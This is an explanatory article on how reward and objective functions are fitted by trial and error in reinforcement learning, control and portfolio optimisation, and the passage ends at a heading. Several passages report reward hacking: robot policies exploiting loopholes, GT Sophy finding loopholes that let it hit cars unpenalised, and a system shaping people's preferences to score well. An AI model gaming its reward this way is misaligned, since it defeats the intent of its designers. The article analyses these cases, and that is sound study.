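# Why real-world reward functions are unknown, and how practitioners fit them by iteration

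## What is a reward function, and why does real work not come with one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number after each action and adjusts itself to increase their total over time. Other fields use similar formulas. Portfolio software maximises one that weighs expected gain against risk, and the planner in a self-driving car looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. All such formulas are called objective functions. A computer searches for the best answer, but a person has to supply the formula that defines what counts as good.

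Textbook exercises usually provide the reward function, but in most practical work nobody knows it. Engineers write a guess and revise it as they see what behaviour it produces.

### One short drive

At any moment a car is in some state (its position, its speed, what is around it) and takes some action. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, written τ, which is simply the sequence of states and actions. The reward function R looks at one step of that sequence, from state s through action a to the next state s', and gives a number. The sum of those numbers is the return:

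G(τ) = Σ R(s, a, s')

(In finance, "return" means the gain on an investment, which is a different thing.)

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Bradley Knox compares two drives under a reward function that looks sensible at first. It gives +1 for each step of progress towards the destination and −1 for a collision. One car makes four steps of progress and crashes on the fifth, so its return is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3. The other car stays parked and gets 0. An optimiser using this function will favour the drive that crashes, because a collision cancels out only one step of progress, which its writer did not intend.

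Traffic is uncertain, so one policy produces different trajectories on different days. What reinforcement learning tries to maximise is therefore the average return over the trajectories that a policy π produces:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Suppose the designer now gives a reward of +10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. This ranks the three outcomes correctly. Yet a policy that arrives on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is still better than staying parked. In fact, any policy that crashes on fewer than one trip in six scores higher than not driving at all. The designer therefore has to get the sizes of the rewards right as well as their order, and the sizes are much harder to judge by eye.

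Many reward problems also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count less. With a factor of 0.9, the crash on the fifth step of the first example counts for −0.66 instead of −1, and the return drops from 3 to about 2.8. For tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, discounting is not usually considered part of the task's definition. Nearly all the driving research reviewed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses it anyway, because it helps learning.

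The same quantities go by different names elsewhere, which Knox and colleagues line up roughly as follows.

| Field | Total over a whole trajectory | Number at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning, control theory | cost (sign reversed) | cost (sign reversed) |
| Utility theory | utility | no separate name |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness (approximately) | no separate name |

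A cost function is a reward function with its sign flipped, so the goal is to minimize it. A utility function scores a whole outcome at once, and the objective J is then the expected utility.

People need one more quantity, the task metric, by which they judge the result. For a taxi fleet it might be the share of trips that end at the right address without a collision. It need not be the same formula as the reward function used in training. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, keeps the two apart in its definition of the designer's problem:

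R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a candidate reward function R, and produces a policy. A score S measures how well the policy's behaviour matches an instruction I, which states what the designer asked for. The best reward function is the one whose policy scores highest. On this definition, a reward function is only a means to a high-scoring policy and may look nothing like S, but someone must have S to identify the best one.

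### Games come with a score

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that Atari video games keep a running score and board games end with a winner, which is much of why researchers like these games. Answering emails or running a business has no such score or winner, and the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends.

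The reward function for the Go program AlphaGo gives zero for every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that it is not always clear and agreed when a game of Go is over and who has won, so the programmers used a rule set under which a computer can score any game. The reward function for the racing game Gran Turismo took more work. Sony's researchers first rewarded their program for progress around the track, and it learned to stay behind a fast opponent, which earned reward for progress without risking a collision. They then added a separate reward for overtaking. They also had to include sportsmanship in the formula, because it is important in racing, even though it is only loosely defined.

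So the distinction between games and real tasks is not absolute. Still, "we do not program the world," as Mathewson puts it, whereas people built the games and could build the scoring in with them.

Driving is an example of a task that doesn't come with a reward function. Knox and colleagues think a driving objective might need to include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to express each of these as a number and then combine them into one, usually as a weighted sum. A fine is measured in dollars and a delay in minutes, and breaking the law can lead to both, or to time in prison. The designer has to weigh these against each other without a rulebook that gives the conversion rates.

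Investing resembles a game more closely, in that its results are already numbers, and reward functions in currency units are common in research on stock trading. But each portfolio has a range of possible gains and losses, so an investor choosing between portfolios has to decide how much extra gain would make a given risk of loss worth taking. Market prices don't settle this, and two people with identical forecasts can reasonably decide differently.

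### Hints, loopholes and the textbook advice

Standard textbooks say little about how to design a reward function when no performance metric is known. Knox and colleagues count four paragraphs on the subject in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard text, though the book has a longer section on reward signals in general. Russell and Norvig, in the standard text on artificial intelligence, recommend designing metrics "according to what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment", not how the designer thinks the program should behave. Sutton and Barto agree, and would put any knowledge about good methods into the program's starting point rather than its reward function.

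Rewarding a method instead of an outcome can go wrong, as in the example of a program learning to cross a grid to a goal square. A reward function that measures the outcome gives −1 for every step until the program arrives. The return is then minus the travel time, so maximising it means arriving quickly. A reward function that rewards a method gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for every other step, and the program then maximises its return by stepping forward and back forever. Knox uses both versions in teaching.

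The advice is hard to follow because a sparse reward, such as +1 for winning and nothing before that, gives a beginner almost no information, since a beginner never wins. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off in which rewards that closely match the designer's intent are often too sparse to learn from, while rewards that are easy to learn from can pull behaviour away from that intent. According to Mathewson, when OpenAI's researchers trained a program to play the team game Dota 2 on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly than with their hand-weighted mixture of game signals, and partly stalled midway.

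Reward shaping means adding hints to the reward to speed up learning. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer can give every state a "potential", add the difference in potential to the reward for each move, and leave the best policy unchanged. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum of the added rewards depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends. If every ending has the same potential, every route from the same start gets the same total. In the five-step drive, suppose the potential equals the progress made and resets to zero at the end. The car then loses its four points when it crashes, so the return becomes −1 and staying parked is better. Arriving then needs a reward of its own. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows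 something more about the task.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the written reward function but fails to do what its designer wanted. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the program is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula. A test in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* supports them. Among 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the walking and crawling tasks, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the loophole was in the reward function and did not depend on learning.

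### Three meanings of "unknown"

"Nobody knows the right reward function" can mean that the preferences behind it are unwritten, tacit or unsettled. Driving has examples of all three.

An unwritten preference is one that people already hold but have not managed to put into a formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this case with a designer whose true reward function is too complex to specify exactly, and a machine that optimises a proxy that only approximates it. The parked car is one example, since everybody agrees that parking is better than crashing. Knox and colleagues give another, in which a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it covers. A service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would certainly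 choose the second for their own commutes. In these cases the score S exists, if only in somebody's head, and each bad result points to an error in the formula.

When a preference is tacit, people can recognise a good result but cannot state the rule they are using. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addresses tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior" and may be unable to demonstrate it. Preferences about ride comfort are probably tacit too. Passengers get scared when a driver brakes later than they would have, even if the car was never in danger. Knox and colleagues are confident that passenger experience matters but concede that they do not know exactly what to measure. Fitting a reward function to such judgements assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly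 and allow exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be no easier than finding it.

People's standards for recognising a good result can also change as they judge more cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading text from language models, participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Their standards shifted as they graded, which the study calls criteria drift. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A person in this position can evaluate S case by case, but may apply different standards to later cases than to earlier ones.

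An unsettled preference has no definite form yet, often because the people concerned want different things. A car's behaviour affects its passengers, its manufacturer, regulators, cyclists and the residents of the street, and how much each should count may vary by region, even for the same car. Mathewson observes that people also disagree with themselves from one day to the next. How much people disagree depends on the question. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated simulated robots, and their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had done the task but only 0.54 on whether it had done it naturally. There were only two raters, and they agreed almost completely about the flailing humanoids, for which 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. They agreed less about robot arms and robots assisting patients, where failure is harder to see.

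*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people construct preferences as they interact with a system. The system then helps produce the signals it is meant to satisfy, and it can score well by changing what people want. Leike and colleagues call the question of whose preferences should count obviously important, but leave it outside their proposal. Even if a single number could express a settled preference, there is no single S to maximise for an unsettled one. Engineers can still adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right, but the resulting reward function will depend on who judged the behaviour.

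## How is a reward function fitted by iteration, and how common is this?

Reinforcement learning researchers call the practice of guessing a reward function and then revising it trial-and-error reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records that they also call it "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a neural network in small steps. Control engineers call it tuning.

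### One round of the loop

A designer first chooses the terms of the weighted sum, such as progress, collisions and jerky steering, and guesses their initial weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward function while thinking aloud. One participant had four situations to score and gave −1 to the worst, 1 to the best and −0.25 to a third. For the fourth, the participant said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

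Next, a learning algorithm or a planner searches for the policy that scores best under the formula, and the designer watches how that policy behaves. If something looks wrong, the designer decides which term is responsible, changes its weight (or adds or removes a term) and runs the optimiser again. The designer repeats this until the behaviour is good enough.

Bad behaviour may come from the formula, or from an optimiser that failed to find the policy the formula favours. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest changing a recorded stretch of bad behaviour just enough to remove the fault, then calculating the return of both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the formula probably rewards the fault. For example, the program described earlier earns 1 for each step towards a goal square, and it paces forward and back forever. It earns 50 in 100 steps of pacing but only 6 for walking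 the six steps to the goal, so the formula is to blame. If the direct walk had scored higher, the designer should have examined the training instead of changing the weights.

Each round of fitting a reward function in reinforcement learning needs a new training run, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this repeated training a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning in real applications. A designer can avoid some runs by testing a formula before training on it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, keep pairs of trajectories in which a judge has already marked the better one. They score a formula by counting the pairs it ranks the same way as the judge, subtracting the pairs it ranks the opposite way, and dividing by the total. A formula that matches the judge on nine pairs out of ten scores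 0.8, and one that assigns numbers at random scores about 0. They train only on the candidates with the best scores.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in versions of the loop where a language model designs the reward, most rounds change the weights of the terms but not the terms themselves. This is probably why extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains in these versions.

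### Steering back to the lane centre

A small problem from control engineering shows what the designer is choosing when choosing a weight. A car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each time step the controller moves it sideways by u metres, so its next position is x' = x + u. The engineer wants the car near the centre but doesn't want it to lurch, and so writes a cost for each step:

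q·x² + r·u²

The weight q sets how much being off-centre counts, and r sets how much sideways movement counts. Nobody knows the right q and r.

For any given q and r, the engineer can find the best controller with algebra. Suppose the total future cost of starting x metres off-centre is P·x², for some number P. The best move u is then the one that minimises r·u² + P·(x + u)², which is u = −x·P/(r + P). Putting this move back into the total cost gives P² = q·(P + r), and so

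P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

So at each step the car corrects a fraction P/(r + P) of its error. With q = 1, a car that starts one metre off-centre behaves as follows.

| r | Share corrected each step | Error after one step | Error after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 8 cm | under 1 mm |
| 1 | 62% | 38 cm | 6 cm |
| 10 | 27% | 73 cm | 39 cm |

Each of the three controllers is optimal for its own cost function, so the engineer cannot choose between them mathematically. Instead, the engineer rides in the car with each setting and keeps the one that feels right. In a problem this small, the engineer can also work backwards from the desired behaviour. A car that corrects a share f of its error at each step needs r/q = (1 − f)/f², so an engineer who wants to correct half the error each time can set r to twice q and skip the test rides. There is no such shortcut with a dozen terms and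 a learning algorithm in place of the algebra, so designers iterate.

Doubling both weights to q = 2 and r = 2 also doubles P, so the car still corrects 62% of its error. The test ride can therefore determine the ratio of the weights but not their sizes. Adding potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, would give still more formulas with the same best policy, so the formula an engineer settles on is one of many that produce the behaviour they liked.

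### "This looks right" as the standard

In this example, the engineer fits the cost function to their own sense of the ride, which is the real standard. Most reward design works the same way. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one objective serves people's interests better than another, and no written account of how designers usually decide. In their experience, designers look at the trained policies, judge them subjectively, and think about how the formula might be causing whatever they dislike. Mathewson similarly describes the usual test of success as whether the people involved find the resulting behaviour meaningful or intelligent.

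The previous section gave the formal version, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA; Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026): choose R to maximise S(L(E, R), I). In the lane example, the environment E is the rule x' = x + u, the reward function R is minus the cost, L is the algebra that turns R into a controller, the instruction I is to keep to the lane comfortably, and S is how the ride feels.

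Lee and colleagues built on Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who were thinking about animals. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but an animal's own rewards are things like the taste of food. Singh and colleagues therefore separated a fitness function F, which scores a whole lifetime, from the reward function r that an animal or program learns from while it lives. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

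r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of the program learning in one environment, and the average runs over a range of environments.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a simulated creature in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. It gained nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice, rewarding only being fed, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The creature learned to drink because being thirsty as well as hungry carried a slightly larger penalty, but a much larger one would have kept it at the water.

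Those four numbers were chosen for the behaviour they led to over a lifetime of learning. Read as a list of preferences, they would imply that a fed creature ought to be thirsty, since that earns 1 instead of 0.5, and nobody wanted that. A fitted reward function may make little sense except in terms of the behaviour it leads to.

Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because they had written F in a form a computer could calculate. A person designing by hand tries a few formulas and stops at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best. The designer's scoring may also shift along the way, like the standards of the text graders in the previous section. Ma and colleagues note that designers often work out what they expect of a good policy only by watching several imperfect ones.

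### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

Sony's racing program, GT Sophy, is an unusually well-documented case. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes its reward function as a "hand-tuned linear combination". The terms cover progress, leaving the track, hitting walls, tyre slip, passing, and three kinds of collision. The passing term adds reward for gaining ground on a nearby car and subtracts the same amount for losing it. Without the penalty, the program could have earned endless reward by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back.

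The collision terms took longer to get right. Racing rules forbid only some contact, and human stewards decide which. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team began with a penalty for every collision. The program then braked too readily and gave way when opponents came near, because it lost reward even for crashes that other drivers caused. To confirm the cause, the team trained a version with very large penalties. That version pulled off the road and waited for everyone to pass before driving on alone.

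The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the program had caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every set of rules had a loophole that let the program hit other cars without penalty. Just over a week before its first race against top human drivers, in July 2021, expert testers said the program's driving would get it disqualified. The team switched to a small penalty for any collision plus larger ones for the worst kinds, and trained a new batch of policies. The program lost the team event 86–70, with two collision infractions to the humans' one. In October, after more changes to the rewards, the network and the training opponents, it won 104–52.

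The formula again included a penalty for every collision, but this time the program did not become timid. Sony AI attributes this to better driving skill and a better mix of opponents in training. In terms of the definition, L and E had changed, so the same term in R produced different behaviour. By contrast, policies trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. A designer who sees timid driving therefore can't tell just by watching whether the penalty is too large or the training opponents are too rough.

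Retraining with one term removed gives better evidence. When Wurman and colleagues retrained without the collision penalties, the program became so aggressive that stewards and test drivers considered it unsporting. But training a policy to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations, so no team could run this check on every change.

People also chose the final policy. A committee reviewed rankings, plots and videos, and test drivers gave their opinions. For the crowded start at Le Mans, the team tried many variations of the reward function until the test drivers accepted how the program behaved. Other projects have tuned their reward functions less. Mathewson reports that experts set the weights for OpenAI's Dota 2 program at the start and changed them only a handful of times.

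### How many designers work this way

In the available counts, nearly all practitioners fit reward functions by trial and error, but the samples are small. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Even if those 24 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

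The think-aloud study had 30 participants, most of them students. In a one-hour session, 28 of them tried at least two reward functions, and the average was 4.1. About half of the participants named a specific error before making a change, as the loop requires. The study used a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task, with a known score that the available algorithms could learn from directly. All but one participant added shaping rewards anyway, which suggests that tuning is partly habit. The set-up also encouraged tuning, since participants had to train at least three policies and could win a small bonus for a good one.

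Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and learned from the researchers how eight of the reward functions were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the program learned to drive satisfactorily. Booth and colleagues cite this as a finding about all the surveyed publications, but it covers only those eight.

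No newer count seems to exist. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) is a later study of practitioners, but it gave them ready-made reward functions to choose between and did not count how many design their own by trial and error. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reward design "remains largely a manual process of trial and error". *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and colleagues and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* say much the same, and these three all cite Booth and colleagues in support. The often-repeated claim is therefore based on what about thirty people, most of them researchers, said about their own work. Still, it fits what individual projects report, and Mathewson quotes a 2007 paper by Doya that already said design "takes a lot of trial and error". The exact percentage is uncertain, but the practice is unlikely to be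 rare.

### Which tuning is legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to most of this tuning. They think the reward function defines the problem and the learning algorithm is a candidate solution, so nobody should change the first to suit the second. They also worry that a designer may fit the reward function to one algorithm and one set of tests, a concern that Booth and colleagues later investigated.

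In the lane example, tuning can go wrong if the steering responds one step late and the engineer's model leaves this out. With r = 0.1, a car that starts one metre left of centre swings 91 cm to the right, then 82 cm back to the left, and keeps weaving. With r = 10, it moves smoothly to the centre, so an engineer tuning by feel would choose r = 10. But the late steering caused the weaving, and r = 10 greatly overstates how much the passengers mind sideways movement. Once a mechanic repairs the steering, the car will still be 39 cm off-centre after three steps, for no reason a passenger would recognise.

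Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. One is tuning shaping rewards, which are part of the solution, as long as the designer keeps them separate from the true reward function. For example, a heavy collision penalty can teach a beginner policy never to move. A designer could fix the true penalty at a level that reflects how much risk people will accept, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. The designer may then experiment freely with how fast to raise it, since the true penalty stays the same.

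In the other case, watching the behaviour changes the designer's view of the task, and the designer changes the reward function only to match the new view. An engineer might ride in the car at r = 0.1, with the steering working perfectly, and discover that passengers hate quick corrections. The engineer would then raise r to correct a mistake about what passengers want. This is the same edit as in the late-steering example, but made for a different reason, and a reader can't tell from the finished formula which reason led to it.

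Singh and colleagues' framework is more permissive. In their framework, the fitness function defines the problem and the reward function is part of the solution, so a designer may tune the reward function in any way that raises fitness. How much this differs in practice from Knox and colleagues' position depends on whether the designer has a score they cannot adjust. Sony's team had one, because the races awarded points and independent stewards judged the driving. Tuning the penalties could not make the races easier to win. A designer who relies only on their own approval has no such check, and after ten training runs may accept behaviour they would have rejected at the start.

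Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, eight used shaping rewards, and none of the eight explicitly separated these from the true reward. Most of the eight compared their policies by some measure other than return, so the policies can be judged independently of the reward function. But unless a paper also reports the return, a reader who learns that a policy often crashes cannot tell whether the reward function encouraged the crashes or the algorithm failed to learn what the function rewarded.

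## How do investors and traders arrive at an objective?

Investors measure their results in money, but an objective function that only maximises expected gain ignores risk. Suppose an investor expects stocks to earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash. A program that maximises expected gain will put all of the investor's money into stocks. If it can borrow at the cash rate, it will borrow without limit to buy more, since every borrowed dollar adds five cents a year to the expected gain. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024), a survey of trading programs, mentions that researchers sometimes simplify the problem by assuming no risk aversion, which leads to "total investment".

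Most investors would refuse such a portfolio, because they care about things this objective leaves out. Stock prices fluctuate, and borrowing to invest (leverage) multiplies losses as well as gains. Investors also dislike drawdowns, which are falls in the portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. Trading costs money, through fees and because a large order moves the price. Professional managers must also follow rules that others set. Caner and Fan (2024), in *Portfolio Analysis in High Dimensions with TE and Weight Constraints*, trace limits on the size of holdings to regulation and to fund prospectuses, which describe how a fund will use investors' money.

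Even a single purchase involves a trade-off. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) describe how their team at JPMorgan carries out large orders for pension funds and other clients. In the team's experience, "there are no solutions, only trade-offs". Buying a large block of shares quickly pushes the price up. Buying slowly avoids this, but the price may rise for other reasons while the client waits. The best speed depends on how much the client minds each problem, so two clients with the same order may need different treatment.

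### Markowitz's formula

In 1952 Harry Markowitz, then a 25-year-old graduate student, turned the trade-off between gain and risk into an optimisation problem. As Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, this became the dominant quantitative method for building portfolios. One popular version is:

maximise μᵀw − γwᵀΣw

Here w lists the fraction of the money in each asset, and the fractions must add up to 1. The list μ gives the expected gain on each asset, so μᵀw is the expected gain on the whole portfolio. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of how much each asset's price varies and how closely each pair of assets moves together. The variance of the portfolio's gain is wᵀΣw, the square of its volatility. The risk aversion parameter γ is the weight on variance.

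The entries of μ and Σ are forecasts, which investors can check against later prices. When practitioners asked Markowitz how to choose these forecasts, he replied, "That's your job, not mine." Investors can't check γ against later prices, because it describes how much risk they are willing to take for a given gain.

An example with one risky asset shows how people choose γ anyway. Suppose an investor divides money between stocks and cash, and expects stocks to earn 5% a year more than cash with a volatility of 20%. The variance of stocks is then 0.2² = 0.04. If w is the fraction in stocks, the objective is

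0.05w − 0.04γw²

This is largest where its slope, 0.05 − 0.08γw, is zero, so the best fraction is w = 0.625/γ.

| γ | Fraction in stocks | Expected gain above cash | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1.04 | 60% | 3.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Few people could say whether their γ is nearer 1 or 2. But an investor may already know that they want about 60% in stocks, and this investor "has" a γ of about 1.04. The preference comes from the outcome they want, just as an engineer can work out the weights for a steering controller from how quickly the car should return to its lane. (Some texts write γ/2 in the formula, which doubles the number without changing the portfolio.)

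Boyd and colleagues find γ hard to interpret and recommend that managers set a target volatility instead, such as 8% a year. In the example, that target puts 40% in stocks, as does a γ of about 1.56. A volatility target is easier to judge than γ, but someone still has to choose it. Software vendors also present γ as something to adjust. In 2010, MSCI, which sells the Barra portfolio optimiser, described its risk aversion parameters as tools that let managers control portfolio risk.

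Theory does supply a value of γ for one goal, which is to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. An investor with this goal should maximise the average of log(1 + R), where R is the portfolio's gain in each period. For small gains this is close to R − R²/2, which makes γ about 1/2. In the example, such an investor would borrow a quarter of their wealth to hold 125% in stocks. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (Boyd, Busseti and colleagues, 2017) notes that these growth-maximising portfolios, known as Kelly portfolios, tend to be too risky in practice, so useful values of γ are probably higher. In other words, people raised γ because they disliked the portfolios that the theory recommended.

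### Turning the knobs

Three of the seven people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at BlackRock, the asset manager, and the paper explains how to use optimisation in actual trading. Its objective subtracts three things from the expected gain:

expected gain − γ_trade × trading cost − γ_hold × holding cost − γ_risk × risk

Holding costs include the fee for a short position, in which a trader borrows an asset and sells it, hoping its price will fall. Boyd and colleagues advise managers to treat the cost parameters, γ_trade and γ_hold, as "'knobs' that we turn to achieve trading behavior that we like", although on a literal reading both should be 1, since a dollar of cost cancels a dollar of gain. A manager judges that behaviour mainly in a back-test, a simulation of the trading rule on historical data.

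Some of the terms they suggest describe costs that nobody expects to pay. One is the cost of selling the entire portfolio. A manager with no plan to sell can still include it to discourage large positions in assets that are hard to sell. Another term grows with the square of each short position. Actual borrowing fees may not rise this way, but the term keeps short positions small. A manager can also add a squared trading cost to discourage large trades, even if they don't think it models trading costs well. As with the rewards of Singh and colleagues' simulated creature, these terms are justified only by the behaviour they produce.

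The 2017 paper includes an example of this tuning, using stocks from the S&P 500 index between 2012 and 2016. Boyd and colleagues first ran 45 back-tests with widely spaced values of γ_trade and γ_risk. Some values of γ_trade gave results so poor that they didn't fit on the graph, while values around 5 gave the best results. A finer search then found a best value of about 6, which means the program did best when its objective counted trading costs at about six times the paper's own estimate.

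A typical forecast in the example was a gain or loss of about 0.3% over the next day, and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 0.05% per trade. This setting multiplies that cost by six, to 0.3%, which roughly cancels the gain from a typical forecast, so the program trades only when a forecast is unusually strong. Some exaggeration is reasonable, because anyone who buys an asset will probably have to pay again to sell it, but a standard way to allow for this is only to double the trading cost. The paper also suggests reading 1/γ_trade as the number of periods over which to spread the cost of a trade. The fitted value would then be a sixth of a day, which is hard to interpret when the program trades once a day.

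In Markowitz's original problem, each value of γ gives the highest expected gain for some level of risk, so choosing between values is purely a matter of preference. This is no longer true once the objective includes trading costs and managers judge it by back-test. Van Zyl, Woolway and Paskaramoorthy (2022) point out in *Pareto Driven Surrogate (ParDen-Sur) Assisted Optimisation of Multi-period Portfolio Backtest Simulations* that some settings then do worse than others on both risk and gain, so every investor can reject them. Their search method finds the remaining settings almost twice as fast, but an investor still has to pick one.

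They also write that the objective function is unknown in reality, meaning that nobody knows how a setting will perform on future data. This is a different problem from not knowing what the investor wants. A back-test could disappoint because the investor's preferences were poorly stated or because the forecasts were poor, and managers can adjust the same settings to compensate for either.

### A test with 74 stocks

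*Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* tests how much the extra terms and limits matter. Boyd and colleagues simulated daily trading in 74 large US companies over about 17 years, starting with $1 million. All the optimised portfolios had a target volatility of 10% a year. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average gain above the interest on cash divided by the volatility.

| Method | Yearly gain | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
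|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in every stock | 14.1% | 20.1% | 0.66 | 50.5% |
| Basic Markowitz | 3.7% | 14.5% | 0.19 | 78.9% |
| Basic, with limits on each holding | 20.2% | 11.5% | 1.69 | 30.0% |
| Basic, with a limit on leverage | 22.9% | 11.9% | 1.86 | 14.9% |
| Basic, with a limit on trading | 19.0% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 25.0% |
| Basic, with an allowance for forecast errors | 15.7% | 9.0% | 1.64 | 24.7% |
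| All of these together | 38.6% | 8.7% | 4.32 | 7.0% |
| All together, tuned every year | 41.8% | 8.8% | 4.65 | 6.4% |

The basic method did worse than splitting the money equally, which needs no forecasts. An optimiser puts the most money where the forecasts are most favourable, and those forecasts are often the most wrong. At its most extreme, the basic portfolio held positions worth more than nine times the investor's wealth. Capping each stock at 10% of the portfolio, and each short position at 5%, raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.19 to 1.69. The caps help because they reduce the damage from bad forecasts, even if the investor has no desire for smaller positions in themselves.

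The combined version replaces the strict limits on risk, leverage and trading with penalties for exceeding them, and each penalty needs a weight. Boyd and colleagues say that larger weights make violations rarer, but that otherwise "it is hard to know what values should be used". To get starting values, they ran the strict version on five years of earlier data and calculated, for each day, how much slightly loosening each limit would improve the objective. They set the weights for risk and trading at the 70th percentile of these daily values. The leverage limit rarely made a difference, so they set its weight at a quarter of the largest daily value.

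At the start of each year, they then tuned five weights on the previous two years of data:

1. Raise one weight by 25% and run the back-test again.
2. If the result is better, keep the new value.
3. If not, cut the original weight by 20% and keep that value if it does better.
4. Move to the next weight, and stop when a full pass through all five brings no improvement.

The program used the tuned weights to trade throughout the following year, so the results in the table come from data not used for tuning.

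To use this procedure, Boyd and colleagues had to define "better". They required a higher Sharpe ratio, with yearly turnover (a measure of trading) of at most 50, leverage of at most 2 and volatility of at most 15%. A manager who cared most about drawdowns could have run the same procedure with a limit on drawdown and ended up with different weights. The score S, from the earlier notation for reward design, is now a formula that a computer can calculate, but people still had to decide what went into it and where to set the limits.

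In one of these tuning runs, the weight on trading costs fell from 1 to 0.64 over 45 back-tests. The 2017 search had raised the same weight to about 6. Among other differences, the later set-up has a separate penalty for heavy trading, which also discourages trades, and it forecasts a week ahead instead of a day. An investor's dislike of trading costs can hardly explain the difference in weights, because a dollar of cost is the same loss in both set-ups.

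Tuning a portfolio is much faster than tuning GT Sophy, which took a week or more to train each policy. The 17-year simulation took 104 seconds on a laptop, and Boyd and colleagues estimate that one processor with 32 threads could run about 20,000 one-year back-tests in an hour. A manager can therefore test many settings, but testing many makes it easy to find some that fit the past by luck.

Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the Sharpe ratios above 4 are not realistic. They made their forecasts by adding random noise to each stock's actual future returns, with enough noise that the forecasts got the direction right 52.1% of the time. They also included only companies with price data for the whole period, which introduces survivorship bias because companies that failed along the way are missing. They argue that the differences between methods are still meaningful, which is plausible for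 the largest gaps. But real forecasts, unlike random noise, can be wrong in the same direction for months, so the size of each improvement could be quite different in practice. Most of the improvement came from deciding which limits and penalties to include, while yearly tuning added only about 8% to the Sharpe ratio.

### Limits and mandates

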